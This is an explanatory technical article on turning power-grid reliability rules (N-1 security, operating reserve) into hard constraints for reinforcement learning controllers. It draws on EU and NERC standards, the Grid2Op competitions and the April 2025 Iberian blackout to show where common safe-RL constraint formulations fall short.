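# Encoding reliability criteria as hard constraints for reinforcement learning grid controllers

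## How a grid is operated, and what a learned controller would decide

A power grid carries electricity from power plants to the homes and factories that use it. A transmission system operator (TSO) runs the high-voltage part from a control room. Its staff decide which lines stay in service, how much each generator produces and which plants start up for the next day. Researchers, some of them employed by TSOs, have trained controllers for part of this work using reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which decisions give good results. Such a controller would have to obey the same reliability rules as the staff. The main ones require that the system keep working after the loss of any single component (N-1 security) and that the operator hold generating capacity in reserve. Building these rules into a learned controller so that it cannot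 break them is still an open engineering problem.

### Balance, voltage and heat

Grids store very little electricity, so generation has to match consumption at every moment. The frequency of the grid's alternating current (AC), nominally 50 cycles per second (Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America, shows whether the two are in balance. When consumption exceeds generation, the heavy rotors in power plants supply the difference from their kinetic energy, so they slow down and the frequency falls. A surplus of generation speeds them up and raises the frequency. Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2020) write in *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation*, a primer for machine learning researchers, that the whole grid would probably collapse if the frequency moved more than about 2 Hz from nominal.

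Voltage has to stay within roughly 90% to 110% of its nominal value at every point of the network. It depends on reactive power, the part of an AC power flow that moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Generators and power electronics supply reactive power, and motors absorb it. A region that runs short of it can suffer a voltage collapse and black out.

The third limit is heat. A line heats up in proportion to the square of the current it carries. A hot line expands and sags, and if it sags far enough, the current jumps to the ground or a tree. Kelly and colleagues give this as the cause of the 2003 blackout in North America. Protection equipment therefore disconnects an overloaded line before it fails. The line's power shifts at once to the remaining lines and may overload another, which is how a cascading failure starts. Engineers track this risk with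 the line loading ρ, which is the flow on a line divided by its thermal limit. A line is overloaded when ρ is above 1.

### Why nobody can route the power

A grid operator cannot choose which lines carry a plant's output. Power spreads over every path, and more of it flows along paths with lower impedance (a line's opposition to alternating current). *Power Grid Topology Control* (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026) gives an example in which three identical lines join three nodes in a triangle. Node 3 consumes 200 MW. Power costs $50 per megawatt-hour from a generator at node 1 and $100 from one at node 2. Lines 1–2 and 2–3 can each carry 200 MW, but line 1–3 can carry only 100 MW.

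The cheap generator has enough capacity to supply the whole load, but doing so would put 133 MW on line 1–3, which has a limit of 100 MW. The direct path from node 1 to node 3 has half the impedance of the detour through node 2, so it carries two thirds of the generator's power. The cheapest dispatch within the limits has each generator produce 100 MW, which loads line 1–3 exactly to its limit and costs $15,000 an hour.

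Opening line 1–3 forces all the power through node 2, where both lines have room for it, so the cheap generator can serve the whole load and the cost falls to $10,000 an hour. But the load then depends on a single path, and a fault on line 2–3 would black it out. The cost figure does not include this risk.

Engineers solve the AC power flow, a set of nonlinear equations, to find the voltage at every node and the flow on every line for a given operating point (one setting of generation, demand and network connections). A linear approximation, confusingly called DC power flow, leaves out voltage and reactive power and runs far faster.

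### The operator's levers

| Lever | What it does | Timescale |
|---|---|---|
| Inverter control | Adjusts the power and voltage of solar farms, wind farms and batteries through the electronics that connect them to the grid | Milliseconds, automatic |
| Load shedding | Disconnects customers to stop a collapse | 0.2 to 3 seconds as an automatic emergency measure |
| Storage | Charges or discharges batteries | Seconds to minutes |
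| Switching | Opens or closes lines, or splits a substation in two | Immediate once ordered; the choice can take most of an hour |
| Curtailment | Holds wind or solar output below what the weather allows | Minutes |
| Redispatch | Raises generation on one side of a bottleneck and lowers it on the other | Minutes to hours, as fast as each plant can ramp |
| Unit commitment | Chooses which plants will be running | A day ahead; weeks or months ahead for nuclear plants |

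Lines, generators and loads connect at a substation to metal bars called busbars, and there are usually at least two. When the busbars are joined, they act as one node. An operator can split the substation into two nodes by moving some of the connections to the second busbar and opening the coupler between the two. This changes the flows around the substation. Engineers call the resulting pattern of connections the grid's topology.

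Kelly and colleagues rank the remedies for an overloaded line by cost. Switching lines is the cheapest, followed by splitting or joining busbars, then redispatch, and finally cutting off customers. Redispatch is expensive because the operator has to pay plants to depart from their market schedule. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) reports that managing congestion cost €3.3 billion in 2023 and €2.9 billion in 2024 in Germany, where wind power from the north has to reach consumers in the south and west.

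Switching costs almost nothing by comparison, since the circuit breakers are already installed and can often withstand tens of thousands of operations. However, Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) note in *RL2Grid*, a benchmark designed with several TSOs, that engineers disagree about how often a component can safely switch. Westerbeck and colleagues add that each split or disconnection moves the grid further from the fully connected state that operators understand best, and towards less secure states.

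Most research on learned controllers concerns the switching and redispatch rows of the table, where a decision may be needed every few minutes. Other studies cover inverter control (the first row) or unit commitment (the last row).

### Reinforcement learning in outline

In reinforcement learning, an agent makes decisions and an environment responds to them. At each step the agent observes the state, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. For a grid, the state is a snapshot of generation, demand, line flows and connections; for one simulated grid in *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026), it contains 538 numbers. An action uses one of the levers above. The reward encodes what the designer wants. In RL2Grid it is a weighted sum of three terms: a constant for each step that the grid stays up, a term that rises with the lines' spare capacity and turns negative when they overload,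 and a penalty for redispatch costs and energy losses.

The policy is the learned rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the controller observes to the action it takes. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ, the discount factor, is a number just below 1. Its value matters more than it may seem. With five-minute steps and γ = 0.99, a reward eight hours away counts for a little over a third of a reward now, and a reward two days away for about 0.3%. A policy trained that way has almost no incentive to prepare for the day after tomorrow.

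At the start of training, the policy acts almost at random. The algorithm runs it through many simulated episodes and adjusts the network's weights so that actions that turned out better than expected become more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common choice for grids, works this way and limits how much each update can change the policy. Q-learning instead estimates the long-run reward of every available action and picks the action with the highest estimate. AlphaZero, which DeepMind developed for board games, adds a search through possible futures before each move.

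All of these methods learn partly from their own mistakes, and a mistake on a real grid can cause a blackout, so training takes place in a simulator. The policy also learns which outcomes are better almost entirely from the reward. If a designer leaves a limit out of the reward, training does not teach the policy to respect that limit unless breaking it ends the episode.

### Why grid researchers turned to it

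*Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019), from the French transmission system operator RTE, gives two reasons for training such controllers. Optimisation methods that could handle topology took too long to run in a control room, and AI programs had recently beaten top human players at Go and poker, which also have an enormous number of possible moves.

The number of moves on a grid is easy to work out. Suppose a substation has two busbars, and L lines, G generators and D loads connect to it. Each connection can sit on either busbar, and swapping the two busbars changes nothing, which halves the count. Marchesini and colleagues give the number of useful rearrangements as

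2^(L+G+D−1) − 2^(G+D) − 1

where the subtracted terms chiefly remove arrangements that strand generators or loads on a busbar with no line. Four lines, two generators and one load make 55. The count roughly doubles with each extra connection, and at the largest substations in their test grids it passes 65,000.

That is for one substation, whereas Han and colleagues cite 3.9 × 10¹¹ topologies for the whole IEEE 14-bus system, a standard test network with only 14 substations. For one European TSO's grid, Westerbeck and colleagues allowed at most three substation changes and two line disconnections, and still had about 10¹⁹ candidates.

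Evaluating candidates also takes time. With the topology fixed, finding the cheapest generation schedule that respects every limit (the AC optimal power flow problem) can take tens of seconds to minutes on a grid with thousands of nodes, according to *Machine learning-guided real-time AC optimal transmission switching* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). If the solver can also choose which lines to open, it struggles to find any improvement on a grid that size. In day-ahead planning, human planners in Germany typically have about 45 minutes to settle the topology, and those in Belgium aim for under 30, relying largely on experience.

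A trained policy does its heavy computing during training. On a 36-substation test grid with 66,978 possible actions, the learned method in *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) took 0.9 milliseconds per decision. A greedy search over the actions took 184 milliseconds and earned about 6% more reward.

The argument from speed has weakened since 2019, though. *Accelerated DC loadflow solver for topology optimization* (2025) reports that a solver running on graphics processors can compute billions of DC power flows a second. Westerbeck and colleagues used that solver to build a search that loads a real grid, looks for better topologies and checks the best ones with full AC power flows, all in under 15 minutes. The search contains no learned policy, and planners at two European TSOs are testing it. Huang and colleagues used a neural network to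 suggest lines to open and an exact solver to check each suggestion, and found cheaper topologies for a 2,000-node model of the Texas grid within 50 seconds. They also point out that training a reinforcement learning policy for each grid takes a lot of computation, and that the amount grows with the size of the grid.

The case for reinforcement learning is stronger where decisions depend on one another over time, because it is designed to handle such sequences. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in their survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, object that many optimisation methods treat the grid as a single snapshot. But an operator who opens a line at noon may be unable to close it again straight away, and a plant that is ramping up now will still be producing in an hour.

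### Grid2Op and the competitions

Most of this research runs on Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from RTE. At each five-minute step, the agent observes the state of the grid and chooses an action, then the simulator loads the next demand and generation values and solves the power flow again. A scenario often lasts four weeks, or 8,064 steps.

The rules imitate a control room in simplified form. A line disconnects if its loading stays above 1 for three steps in a row, or immediately if its loading passes 2. By default the agent may change one substation and one line per step, and each then has a cooldown before the agent can change it again. The episode ends if any load or generator loses its connection. The simulator handles voltage and balances generation with demand, so the agent mostly has to keep lines from overheating. Before acting, the agent can call a function that simulates an action's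 effect on the current state.

RTE and its partners ran a competition called Learning to Run a Power Network every year from 2019 to 2023, using the platform and its predecessor. The first edition used the 14-substation grid and allowed only switching. In 2020 the organisers moved to grids of 36 and 118 substations, added redispatch, and introduced an opponent that cut heavily loaded lines at random times. More than 300 people took part in the main round. In 2021, agents could raise an alarm when they needed human help. The 2022 edition, repeated in 2023, simulated a power mix with less than 3% fossil fuel.

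An AlphaZero agent won in 2022, but van der Sar and colleagues report that second and third place went to entries without any learning. According to *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021), all of the top ten teams on both tracks of the main 2020 round, including those with the best learned policies, used the simulation function to test actions with a power flow calculation before taking them.

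The platform is a limited test of reliability. Its demand and generation data are realistic but synthetic, and real transmission grids have hundreds or thousands of nodes. Marchesini and colleagues also note that real operators do everything they can to prevent overheating, while the simulator allows an overload for a few steps and then trips the line.

Most importantly, the rules check only the grid's current state. The opponent disconnects some lines, but the rules don't require the grid to withstand outages that don't occur. An agent can therefore complete a four-week scenario even if, at every step, a single further fault could have caused a blackout.

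## What N-1 security and reserve requirements say exactly

A transmission operator breaks the reliability rules as soon as one more fault would do serious damage, even if that fault never happens. The rules set conditions on hypothetical grids, such as the present grid without one of its lines or power stations.

The main European text is the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), which binds TSOs across the EU. Its N-1 criterion requires that after a contingency (the sudden, unplanned loss of a component such as a line or a generating unit), the elements still in operation must cope with the new situation without breaking any operational security limit. Each TSO sets these limits for its own equipment, covering voltage, short-circuit current and the current that each line can carry.

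### The condition as a formula

Write f_l for the flow on line l in the base case (the grid as it stands, before any contingency) and F_l for the line's thermal limit. Base-case security requires

|f_l| ≤ F_l for every line l.

N-1 security adds

|f_l(k)| ≤ F_l for every contingency k on the monitored list and every remaining line l,

where f_l(k) is the flow on l once the grid has settled without k. The voltage at every node has to stay between its limits in each of these cases too. On a grid with 1,000 lines, a list of 1,000 outages produces about a million flow conditions for a single operating point, which makes the criterion expensive to use while training a policy.

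Suppose three identical lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, carry 240 MW from a windy region to a city. Each line carries 80 MW, so the line loading ρ is 0.8 and the base case is within limits. If one line trips, its 80 MW moves to the other two, which then carry 120 MW each, 20% above their limit. Protection equipment would soon disconnect them as well. The three lines can securely carry at most 200 MW, because after a trip the remaining two would then carry exactly 100 MW each. A third of the installed capacity therefore has to stay unused, and an optimiser constrained only by the base-case limits would use it.

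### The linear screen

Operators rarely have time to run a full AC power flow for every contingency. They start with a linear screen, a fast estimate of flows after an outage that uses precomputed sensitivities:

f_l(k) ≈ f_l + d_lk × f_k

The line outage distribution factor d_lk is the share of line k's flow that moves to line l when k trips. In the example it is ½, so line l carries 80 + ½ × 80 = 120 MW after the trip, as found above.

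The factor comes from a trick that avoids removing the line from the model. Let h_l be the fraction of a 1 MW transfer between the two ends of line k that flows over line l, and h_k the fraction that flows over k itself. Now inject an extra amount D at the sending end of k and withdraw it at the receiving end. If line k carries exactly D in total, it takes nothing from the rest of the grid, which then behaves as if k were gone. That requires D = f_k + h_k × D, so D = f_k / (1 − h_k). The flow on l changes by h_l × D, which gives

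d_lk = h_l / (1 − h_k).

For three parallel lines, each h is ⅓ and the factor is ⅓ ÷ ⅔ = ½.

The same calculation shows that the triangle network from Han and colleagues cannot withstand the loss of line 2–3. Its cheapest dispatch puts 100 MW on each of lines 1–3 and 2–3, within every base-case limit. If line 2–3 trips, the factor for line 1–3 is ⅓ ÷ (1 − ⅔) = 1, so line 1–3 would carry 200 MW, twice its limit. No other dispatch helps, because line 1–3 would be the only remaining route to a 200 MW load. If line 1–3 is already open, line 2–3 is the only path to the load, so its h_k equals 1 and the formula divides by zero. Software has to test for that case separately.

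The factors depend on the impedances and the topology, but not on how much each plant produces. The same table therefore works for every redispatch decision. Any switching action makes it out of date, so a policy that switches lines needs separate factors for each candidate action. The screen also leaves out voltage and reactive power. The usual practice is to rank contingencies with it and then run an AC power flow on the worst ones.

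### Which contingencies count

Under the regulation, each TSO draws up its own contingency list, which can differ from the list of every single component that a literal reading of N-1 would give. The regulation classes contingencies as ordinary, exceptional or out-of-range. Ordinary contingencies include the loss of a line, a transformer or a generator. Exceptional contingencies are simultaneous losses with a common cause, such as the loss of both circuits on one set of towers. TSOs must add an exceptional contingency to the list when its consequences would be severe or when weather or operating conditions make it much more likely. They can ignore out-of-range contingencies, such as the loss of a whole substation.

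The contingency list therefore changes from day to day, and a TSO can get it wrong. On 24 July 2021 a wildfire broke out near two parallel 400 kV lines in southern France, a key link with Spain. *CE SA Separation on 24 July 2021* (2021), a report by ENTSO-E, the association of European TSOs, records that nobody had told RTE about the fire, so RTE did not allow for it in its N-1 evaluation. Both lines tripped, and the Iberian Peninsula separated from the rest of the continental grid. A learned controller trained with a fixed contingency list would have the same problem whenever the weather changed which contingencies belonged on it.

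### Preventive and corrective security

The formula above describes preventive security: the limits hold after the fault even if nobody does anything. Corrective security relies on the fact that a line takes some minutes to heat up. It replaces the single condition for each contingency with two:

- |f_l(k)| ≤ S_l immediately after the fault, where S_l is a higher, short-term limit;
- |f_l(k, a_k)| ≤ F_l once the operator has carried out a prepared remedy a_k, within the time that the short-term limit allows.

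Suppose each of the three lines can carry 120 MW for 15 minutes. The 240 MW flow fails the preventive test but passes the corrective one if the operator can reduce the total to 200 MW within 15 minutes of a fault, for instance by raising generation near the city by 40 MW and lowering it in the windy region by the same amount. The lines can then carry a fifth more power than under preventive security, but the city's supply depends on the operator making that reduction in time.

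The European Commission's regulation allows temporary overloads after a contingency if the transmission system operator (TSO) has a remedy ready that it can complete within the permitted time. It also obliges TSOs to consider the risk that the remedy itself fails, including short circuits caused by switching. A TSO that doubts it could act in time must restore N-1 compliance before any fault occurs. If a learned policy were responsible for the remedy, the security of the present operating point would depend on how that policy behaves after a fault, which may be rare in its training data.

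### When the rule gives way

Under the regulation, a grid is in the normal state when it meets its limits now and would still meet them after any listed contingency, counting the available remedies. It is in the alert state when it meets its limits now but at least one listed contingency would violate them even with those remedies. It is in the emergency state when a limit is already violated. TSOs must run a contingency analysis at least every 15 minutes to determine the grid's state. A policy that acts every five minutes, as in Grid2Op, could make three decisions between checks.

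TSOs need not comply with the N-1 criterion during switching sequences or while they prepare and carry out remedial actions. Unless the member state decides otherwise, they also need not comply when the consequences would stay local.

These exceptions are necessary. Suppose the three lines carry a secure 200 MW and one trips. The other two now carry exactly 100 MW each, and no limit is broken. But losing another would put 200 MW on the last line, so the secure flow has fallen to 100 MW. No operator can halve the flow instantly, and the regulation requires a return to the normal state "as soon as possible". If the designer copied the formula directly into a hard constraint, one that must hold at every step, the controller would have no permitted action in the minutes after a fault. The constraint therefore needs a second rule for recovery.

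### Operating reserve

Line limits are not enough when the lost component is a power station, because other plants have to replace its output. Operating reserve is generating capacity that can be called on within minutes if a unit fails or demand exceeds the forecast. In the United States and most of Canada the requirement comes from NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. NERC's *Disturbance Control Standard*, also known as BAL-002-3, obliges the organisations that balance supply and demand to prepare contingency reserve at least equal to their most severe single contingency, which is usually the largest generating unit or import. As a formula, for every unit k,

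Σ r_g ≥ p_k, summed over all units g other than k,

where p_k is the output of unit k and r_g is the reserve on unit g. A unit's reserve is the smaller of its unused capacity and the increase it can achieve in the time allowed, often ten minutes. A plant with 300 MW unused that ramps at 10 MW a minute contributes 100 MW.

After a large loss, the organisation responsible for balancing the grid must restore the balance within 15 minutes. The January 2015 draft of NERC's *Disturbance Control Performance*, a background document, traces this deadline to 1996, when it replaced a 10-minute one. The organisation must then rebuild its reserve for the next loss. The standard excuses it from the recovery deadline if several losses together exceed the most severe single loss. In the July draft, NERC explained that the standard should cover only events that operators plan for, because requiring them to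 use up all reserves could have serious unintended consequences.

Some regions require more reserve. A 2013 version of the standard from WECC, the reliability body for western North America, required the larger of the most severe single loss and the sum of 3% of demand and 3% of generation. In an area with 30,000 MW of demand and 30,000 MW of generation, that sum is 1,800 MW, more than the output of any single reactor in the region.

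European rules divide reserves by function. Frequency containment reserves stop the frequency from moving further after an imbalance, frequency restoration reserves bring it back to nominal, and replacement reserves take over from the restoration reserves so that those are available again. Continental Europe sizes its containment reserves for a sudden loss of 3,000 MW. A TSO enters the alert state if its reserve capacity falls by more than 20% for longer than 30 minutes and it cannot make up the loss.

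Enough total reserve may still not cover an outage, because the reserve has to reach the place where it is needed. Suppose an area's largest unit produces 800 MW and the other plants have 1,000 MW spare, but 500 MW of that sits behind a line with room for only 200 MW more. Only 500 + 200 = 700 MW can be delivered, so the area cannot cover the loss of its largest unit. A controller that only adds up spare capacity would miss this shortfall. To catch it, the operator has to calculate the line flows after the unit trips and the reserves respond, and check them against the same limits as in the N-1 formula.

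### Planning margins are a different requirement

Planners also use "reserve" in a different sense, in the term "planning reserve margin", which is the amount by which installed capacity exceeds expected peak demand. A region with a 50,000 MW peak and 57,500 MW of plants has a margin of 15%. Many North American planners choose the margin so that a capacity shortage occurs on average on no more than one day in ten years. Switching lines or redispatching plants cannot meet this standard, because it depends on which plants exist. A gas plant that takes 90 minutes to start counts towards the margin but contributes nothing to a ten-minute reserve while it is cold.

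The NERC standards split along similar lines. The TOP family covers operations, and the TPL family covers the grid of future years.

| Text | Horizon | Core requirement |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2017/1485 | Real time and operational planning | Check the contingency list at least every 15 minutes and return to the normal state as soon as possible |
| NERC TOP standards | Real time and the next day | Assess the system against actual and possible contingencies at least every 30 minutes |
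| NERC BAL-002-3 | Real time | Prepare reserve for the most severe single loss and restore the balance after it |
| NERC TPL-001 | Years ahead | Simulate contingencies on the future grid and plan corrections where it fails |

A learned controller for real-time operation would have to satisfy the first three.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. It was Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years and the first of its kind, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), which summarises the final report of a 49-member expert panel. It began with voltage that was too high, whereas operators usually fear voltage collapses that start with low voltage. Surplus reactive power raises voltage. Long, lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, while some generators and shunt reactors (coils that operators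 connect for this purpose) absorb it.

The trouble started with two episodes of oscillation, shortly after 12:03 and 12:19. Operators damped them by reconnecting lines and reducing exports, which left the lines more lightly loaded and raised the voltage. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors while the oscillations held the voltage down. From 12:32, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. These plants kept reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so they absorbed less of it as they produced less. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, put the drop in absorption at roughly 100 MVAr (the unit of reactive power).

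At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped on overvoltage protection. The trip disconnected 355 MW of generation that had been absorbing 165 MVAr, and the voltage rose further. Nineteen seconds later 727 MW tripped near Badajoz, then another 928 MW across several provinces. Each trip removed more reactive power absorption, which made the next trip more likely. By 12:33:24 the system had collapsed.

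Most of the usual limits held until the last minute. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish TSO's own account, puts both frequency and voltage within limits at 12:30. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the panel's 472-page report, gives voltages below 420 kV at 12:32 on a nominally 400 kV network. When the Granada transformer tripped, its high-voltage side was at 417.9 kV, also below 420 kV. The official incident scale recorded no voltage violation in Spain. According to gruizlegal's *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a blog post that reproduces a section of the panel's report, this is because the voltage stayed more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, and the scale counts only excursions longer than 30 seconds.

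*Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, disputes that the grid was healthy that morning. It found that the voltage at several places had risen into the emergency range before noon. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power plants in Spain, paid for the review, while Red Eléctrica was defending its own operation of the grid. The two sides may disagree partly because they apply different voltage ranges. The European range ends at 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV, an exception the EU regulation permits. Some plants could lawfully disconnect at 435 kV, so Spain's limit left them no margin, and an operator could stay within it while plants were about to trip.

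An N-1 check on the Granada transformer would have missed the danger for several reasons. The check calculates the settled state after one loss and assumes that everything else stays connected. As Albustami and Taha note, it compares transmission voltages with transmission limits, whereas the relays that tripped these plants measure voltage inside the plant or on its local network. It also ignores how quickly events unfold. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) reports that only about 58% of the Spanish reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and that staff had no time to connect the rest by hand. The result also depends on how the plants are modelled. Red Eléctrica had planned the day assuming that every generator would follow the voltage-control rules, but the panel found that some conventional plants fell short of them and that many protection settings were wrong.

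In its press statement, Red Eléctrica (2025) said that the circumstances "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". That is true if one counts the plants lost, and Rouco Rodríguez, Echavarren Cerezo and Lobato Miguélez (2026), in *The prologue of the Iberian Peninsula blackout on 28th April 2025*, also attribute the collapse to a combination of events. But the first trips helped to cause the later ones, and N-1 security exists to prevent that sequence. It is harder to say whether the Granada trip alone would have caused the collapse, because the voltage was already rising before that trip.

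The regulation covers more than the check. TSOs must set limits that account for when generators disconnect, and must assess dynamic stability at least once a year, or more often when stability limits are close. So the gap on 28 April came largely from how Spain had applied the criterion. A designer who encodes only the steady-state formula would build the same gap into the controller.

More operating reserve would not have closed it either. Power Magazine reports that a little over 2.5 GW of generation had been lost before the peninsula began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe. That is less than the 3 GW loss that the continent's containment reserves are sized for. Automatic load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the collapse, because it responds to low frequency, and cutting off customers when voltage is already too high can raise it further. UKERC's *Reflections From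 the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's conclusion that much higher inertia (the kinetic energy stored in rotating generators) would not have prevented the loss of synchronism.

A controller trained on line loading would probably have made things worse. Reconnecting lines and reducing exports both increase the lines' spare capacity, which RL2Grid rewards, but that morning they also raised the voltage. EPRI counted more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage before the collapse, and warned that rapid switching can outpace security tools that run every five or ten minutes. If a policy switched faster than the staff, it would need a check before each action.

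Albustami and Taha designed a method to detect whether an event will cause overvoltage relays to trip more plants. For each possible event, it estimates the voltage at every overvoltage relay during the seconds in which the relay could act. They tested it in simulation on four standard networks and on a 2,000-node system built to reproduce the Iberian cascade. It flagged every event that led to a second trip within that window, and no plant it classed as safe then tripped. The method needs the actual relay settings, which transmission system operators (TSOs) often lack, so it marks plants with insufficient data as undecided.

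## What makes a constraint hard in reinforcement learning

The N-1 criterion and reserve requirements are conditions that a grid either meets or fails at a given moment. Reinforcement learning works with sums over time and averages over many simulated episodes, so a designer who wants a policy to respect a reliability rule has to express the rule in those terms. The most common ways of doing this permit more violations than they seem to.

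Let c_t equal 1 if the policy breaks a limit at step t, and 0 otherwise. The limit may concern the base case or N-1 security, and the translations work the same way for both.

### Four ways to write a limit

The simplest is a penalty in the reward. Training maximises

E[Σ γ^t (r_t − λ c_t)]

where E is the average over all the episodes the policy could produce, and λ is the price of a violation. If preventing an overload takes redispatch worth 60 units of reward and λ is 50, the best policy lets the line overload. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, warn that a low price leads the policy to ignore the limit, while a high one makes it overcautious and discourages it from exploring.

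The second is a budget. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the violations out of the reward and limits their expected total:

maximise E[Σ γ^t r_t] subject to E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ d

This is the standard formulation in safe reinforcement learning research. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) points out that the best policy under it may have to act at random, which is odd for a control room. If redispatching every time would leave part of the budget unused and never redispatching would exceed it, the optimal policy is to redispatch with some probability between 0 and 1.

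A designer can instead bound the probability of any violation during an episode:

P(c_t = 1 for at least one t) ≤ δ

The last option is to require c_t = 0 at every step of every possible episode. *A Critical Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Techniques in Smart Grid Applications* (Bui, Das and colleagues, 2024) calls this a state-wise constrained Markov decision process. Of the four options, only this one is a hard constraint without modification.

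### One violation a month

Suppose the budget allows one expected violation per 30-day month, or 8,640 five-minute steps, without discounting. A policy that overloads a line for one step every month complies. So does a policy that overloads it for 200 steps in one month out of 200 and never otherwise, because it also averages one violation a month.

The two policies are very different to an operator. The steady policy's overload lasts five minutes, which a line can often tolerate. If the erratic policy's 200 steps are consecutive, the overload lasts almost 17 hours. Protection would disconnect the line long before that, and a cascade could follow about once every 17 years.

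A 1% bound on the probability of a violation makes the comparison worse. It rejects the steady policy, which breaks the limit every month, and accepts the erratic one, which breaks it in 0.5% of months. The bound depends only on whether a violation happens, so a 17-hour overload counts the same as a five-minute one.

A monthly cap should apply to the total in every month, with no averaging across months. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, by Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), shows that such a cap needs a policy with memory. The right action in a given grid situation depends on whether the month's allowance is already spent, so the policy has to observe how much remains. *Sauté RL* (2022) also has the policy observe the remaining allowance.

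| Limit | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 expected violation a month | Complies | Complies |
| At most a 1% chance of any violation in a month | Fails | Complies |
| At most 1 violation in each month, without exception | Complies | Fails |
| No violation at any step | Fails | Fails |

The probability of at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number of violations, as Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) set out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. An undiscounted budget of 0.01 expected violations therefore keeps the chance of any violation at or below 1%. A 1% limit on that chance does not guarantee that the budget is met, since the erratic policy has a 0.5% chance of a violation but an expected count of one. For an event that can happen only once per episode, such as a blackout that ends the episode, the probability and the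 expected count are equal.

It also matters whether the probability applies to a step or to an episode. One of the formulas in Su and colleagues' review bounds the probability at each step. If violations were independent, a policy that respects the limits with 99.99% probability at every step would get through a month without a violation only 42% of the time. For 99% of months to be free of violations, the chance of a violation at each step would have to be about one in 860,000.

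### What discounting does to a budget

The CMDP formula discounts costs the same way as rewards. With γ = 0.99, a violation 1,000 steps away, about three and a half days, has a weight of 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. If a policy respects every limit for those 1,000 steps and then overloads a line at each of the remaining 7,640 steps of the month, its discounted cost is about 0.004, far below a budget of one.

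A policy could exploit this deliberately only if it knew how far into the month it was, and in RL2Grid it observes the current step. Even if the policy couldn't observe the step, the budget would be too weak, because a switching decision today that causes an overload next week barely counts against the budget.

Designers can use a separate discount factor for costs that is closer to 1, or leave costs undiscounted. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) argues that a discounted budget bounds the probability of a violation only if the factor is close enough to 1 and the episode is short enough, and a month of five-minute steps is a long episode. Marchesini and colleagues write their overload budget as an undiscounted sum over the episode, but they define the quantity that the training algorithm compares with the budget as discounted.

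### Why a budget of zero is hard only on paper

If the cost can never be negative, its expected total is zero only if the cost is zero at every step of every possible episode. A budget of zero is therefore equivalent to the every-step constraint, and discounting no longer matters, because any positive weight on a violation makes the total positive. RL2Grid uses this equivalence for its rules against unmet demand and against the grid splitting into islands. In reality these limits apply at every step, and Marchesini and colleagues turn them into cumulative costs with a threshold of zero so that standard algorithms can handle them.

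The argument requires the cost to be zero whenever the limit holds, and it fails if the cost can go negative. Suppose a designer uses ρ − 1 as the cost, which is positive exactly when the line is overloaded. Five steps at ρ = 0.8 then add up to −1, which cancels the +1 from one step at ρ = 2, even though that step would trip the line immediately in Grid2Op.

Even a well-chosen cost can fail to prevent violations, because the algorithm can't compute the expected cost and instead estimates it by averaging over simulated episodes. If a policy would overload a line only under a combination of wind, demand and outages that occurs once in 10,000 months, a training run of 2,000 simulated months has an 82% chance of never producing that combination. The estimated cost is then zero, and nothing in training pushes the policy to behave differently under those conditions.

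More episodes reduce this error but don't eliminate it. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) prove for one training method that violations stay below a bound with high probability. The bound consists of the bias in the estimates and a sampling error that vanishes as the number of episodes grows. They suggest tightening the budget by that amount. A budget of zero can't be tightened this way, because no policy can have an expected violation count below zero. A designer could tighten the limit instead, for example by counting ρ ≥ 0.95 as a violation.

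Training may also fail to eliminate constraint violations. Marchesini and colleagues tested only one constrained algorithm on RL2Grid's 14-substation grid, and it frequently exceeded its thresholds.

### Which methods guarantee a limit

Su and colleagues sort the main families of methods by whether they can guarantee that a policy satisfies a hard constraint or only encourage it to.

| Method | How it works | Class |
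|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Subtracts a fixed price for each violation from the reward | Encourages |
| Lagrangian | Adjusts that price during training | Encourages |
| Barrier term | Adds a term to the training objective that falls steeply near the limit | Encourages |
| Gaussian process | Estimates how uncertain its predictions are and avoids regions that might be unsafe | Encourages, or holds with some probability |
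| Robust training | Trains the policy against worst-case disturbances | Encourages, or holds with some probability |
| Projection | Moves the policy or its action to the nearest permitted one | Guarantees |
| Lyapunov | Permits only actions that keep reducing an energy-like quantity, so that the system settles | Guarantees |
| Shielding | Blocks unsafe actions with rules prepared before training | Guarantees |
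| Safety layer | Corrects each proposed action by solving a small optimisation problem | Guarantees |

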